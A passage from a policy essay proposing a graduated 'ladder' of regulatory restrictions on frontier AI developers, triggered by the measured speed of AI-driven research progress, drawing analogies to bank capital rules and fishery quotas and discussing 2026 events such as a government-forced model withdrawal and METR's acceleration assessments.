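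Most of these would be permanent duties. The speed limit is easier to divide into steps, because Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen substantially. At the highest step, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Lifland quotes Amodei as wanting a well-defined process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but still expects disputed judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

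The US government had already taken a far more abrupt step on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government was in effect licensing models, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

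Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models in a single step. Milder measures evidently existed, since OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The department kept the withdrawal in place for less than three weeks, but Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a regulator not to use such a drastic power at all. A company could learn little from the episode about what would trigger the next withdrawal or how to avoid it. A published ladder could have set out which restrictions come first, what would justify a withdrawal and what would end it.

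### What doesn't carry over from banks and fish

A bank can raise new capital and a depleted fish stock can recover by breeding, but AI capability rarely falls. A developer that withdraws a model or deletes its weights still knows how to train another. If capability were the only trigger, developers would move up the levels but never down, and all of them would eventually reach the highest one.

So restrictions can only be eased when safeguards improve, as happened when a more accurate classifier let Anthropic relax its block on biology questions. A bank's capital ratio is a helpful analogy, because a bank can grow without moving down a zone if its capital grows too. An AI equivalent would compare the strength of a model's safeguards with the danger of its abilities, but nobody has a common unit for the two.

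Bank rules also apply to every insured bank, and a national quota binds every boat in the fishery, but an AI company's policy binds only that company, which is why Anthropic says a developer can't safely stop alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't yet exist.

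The length of Anthropic's wait fits this account, since the company adopted 14 days for itself but recommended 60 to 90 for everyone. The gap may show roughly how much longer a developer will wait when its rivals have to wait too, though Anthropic might also have wanted to start small and learn from the experiment. International fisheries have the same problem, as the mackerel quotas show. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

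Common triggers would help, and Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit and companies could make stricter. They think a shared threshold is already workable for automated AI research and would be possible for cyberattacks if there were better data. They found too little evidence to justify any numerical threshold for biology.

Smaller steps also help only if the trigger moves slowly enough for someone to act at each one. Banks often deteriorated too quickly for this, and many skipped a zone. AI models could skip levels more easily. Under Anthropic's original rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a single training run with 16 times the effective compute of the last one would pass two test points. To use the smaller steps, the developer would have to test the model partway through training and be willing to act on the results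 before the run finished.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below concerns only the danger that AI will speed up its own development too much, and its numbers are invented for illustration. The trigger, *s*, is the speed of a developer's AI progress divided by its speed before AI did much of the research. Outside evaluators estimate it every three months. Between 1.25 and 2, the wait before a new model can help with research increases in proportion, much as some fishing rules cut the catch as a stock shrinks:

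Wait in days = 120 × (*s* − 1.25)

| Speed of progress (*s*) | Wait before research use | Additional step from this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | None | Ordinary safeguards |
| 1.5 | 30 days | Monitoring of every AI agent used in research |
| 1.75 | 60 days | Next training run limited to four times the effective compute of the last |
| 2 or more | 90 days | No new frontier run until evaluators confirm that the developer has passed published security and monitoring tests |

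The training delay at the top step would lapse after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it and gave written reasons. The other steps would end if *s* stayed below the relevant line for two quarters in a row. Throughout, the developer could keep selling its existing models and doing research with older ones.

At 1.97, METR's reported figure for Anthropic in mid-July, this ladder would require an 86-day wait. At 2 it would require 90 days, so the last 0.03 adds less than four days. That 0.03 still determines whether the next training run can start, so a smaller abrupt change remains at the top of the ladder.

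The waits become a real burden as they lengthen. If a developer finishes a new model every 100 days, a 30-day wait lets it use the latest model in research for 70 days before the next one is finished. A 90-day wait leaves only ten days. If it finishes a model every 60 days, a 90-day wait means its researchers never use the latest one.

### Where it could fail

The formula is exact, but its input, *s*, depends on which speed progress is compared with. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed without help from AI, and AI has brought it back to normal. Compared with the old speed, *s* is 1 and there is no wait, but compared with the speed without AI, *s* is 2 and the wait is 90 days. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet its own threshold, because progress might continue at the same pace without accelerating. It also conceded that the threshold had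 "proven difficult to operationalize".

Outsiders may be unable to check the estimate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator using this ladder would need legal access to the data and enough staff to challenge the company's interpretation of it.

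A large improvement could also take a developer through most of the ladder at once, before the middle steps had slowed anything down. If one new model raised *s* from 1.4 to 2.1, the wait would jump from 18 days to 90 and the next training run would be blocked.

Developers might also avoid the wait by calling each new model a minor update. In annawang's proposal, any version that is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait must complete its own, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty. Each version's wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of its weights, so the developer can't backdate it. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a newly trained model could stop another that was already causing damage. But companies could argue over every exemption, and they would also dispute what counts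 as "substantially more capable."

The ladder would not address a model that was very good at virology but no help with AI research. That danger would need its own trigger and responses, probably based on access and monitoring, since a 90-day wait before research use wouldn't stop a customer from asking about viruses. And if one major developer were exempt, the others would lose time to it with every model they finished. They would probably tolerate a 14-day wait for some time, but a 90-day wait would give them strong reasons to find that *s* was lower than the evaluators thought, or to lobby for a change in the formula.
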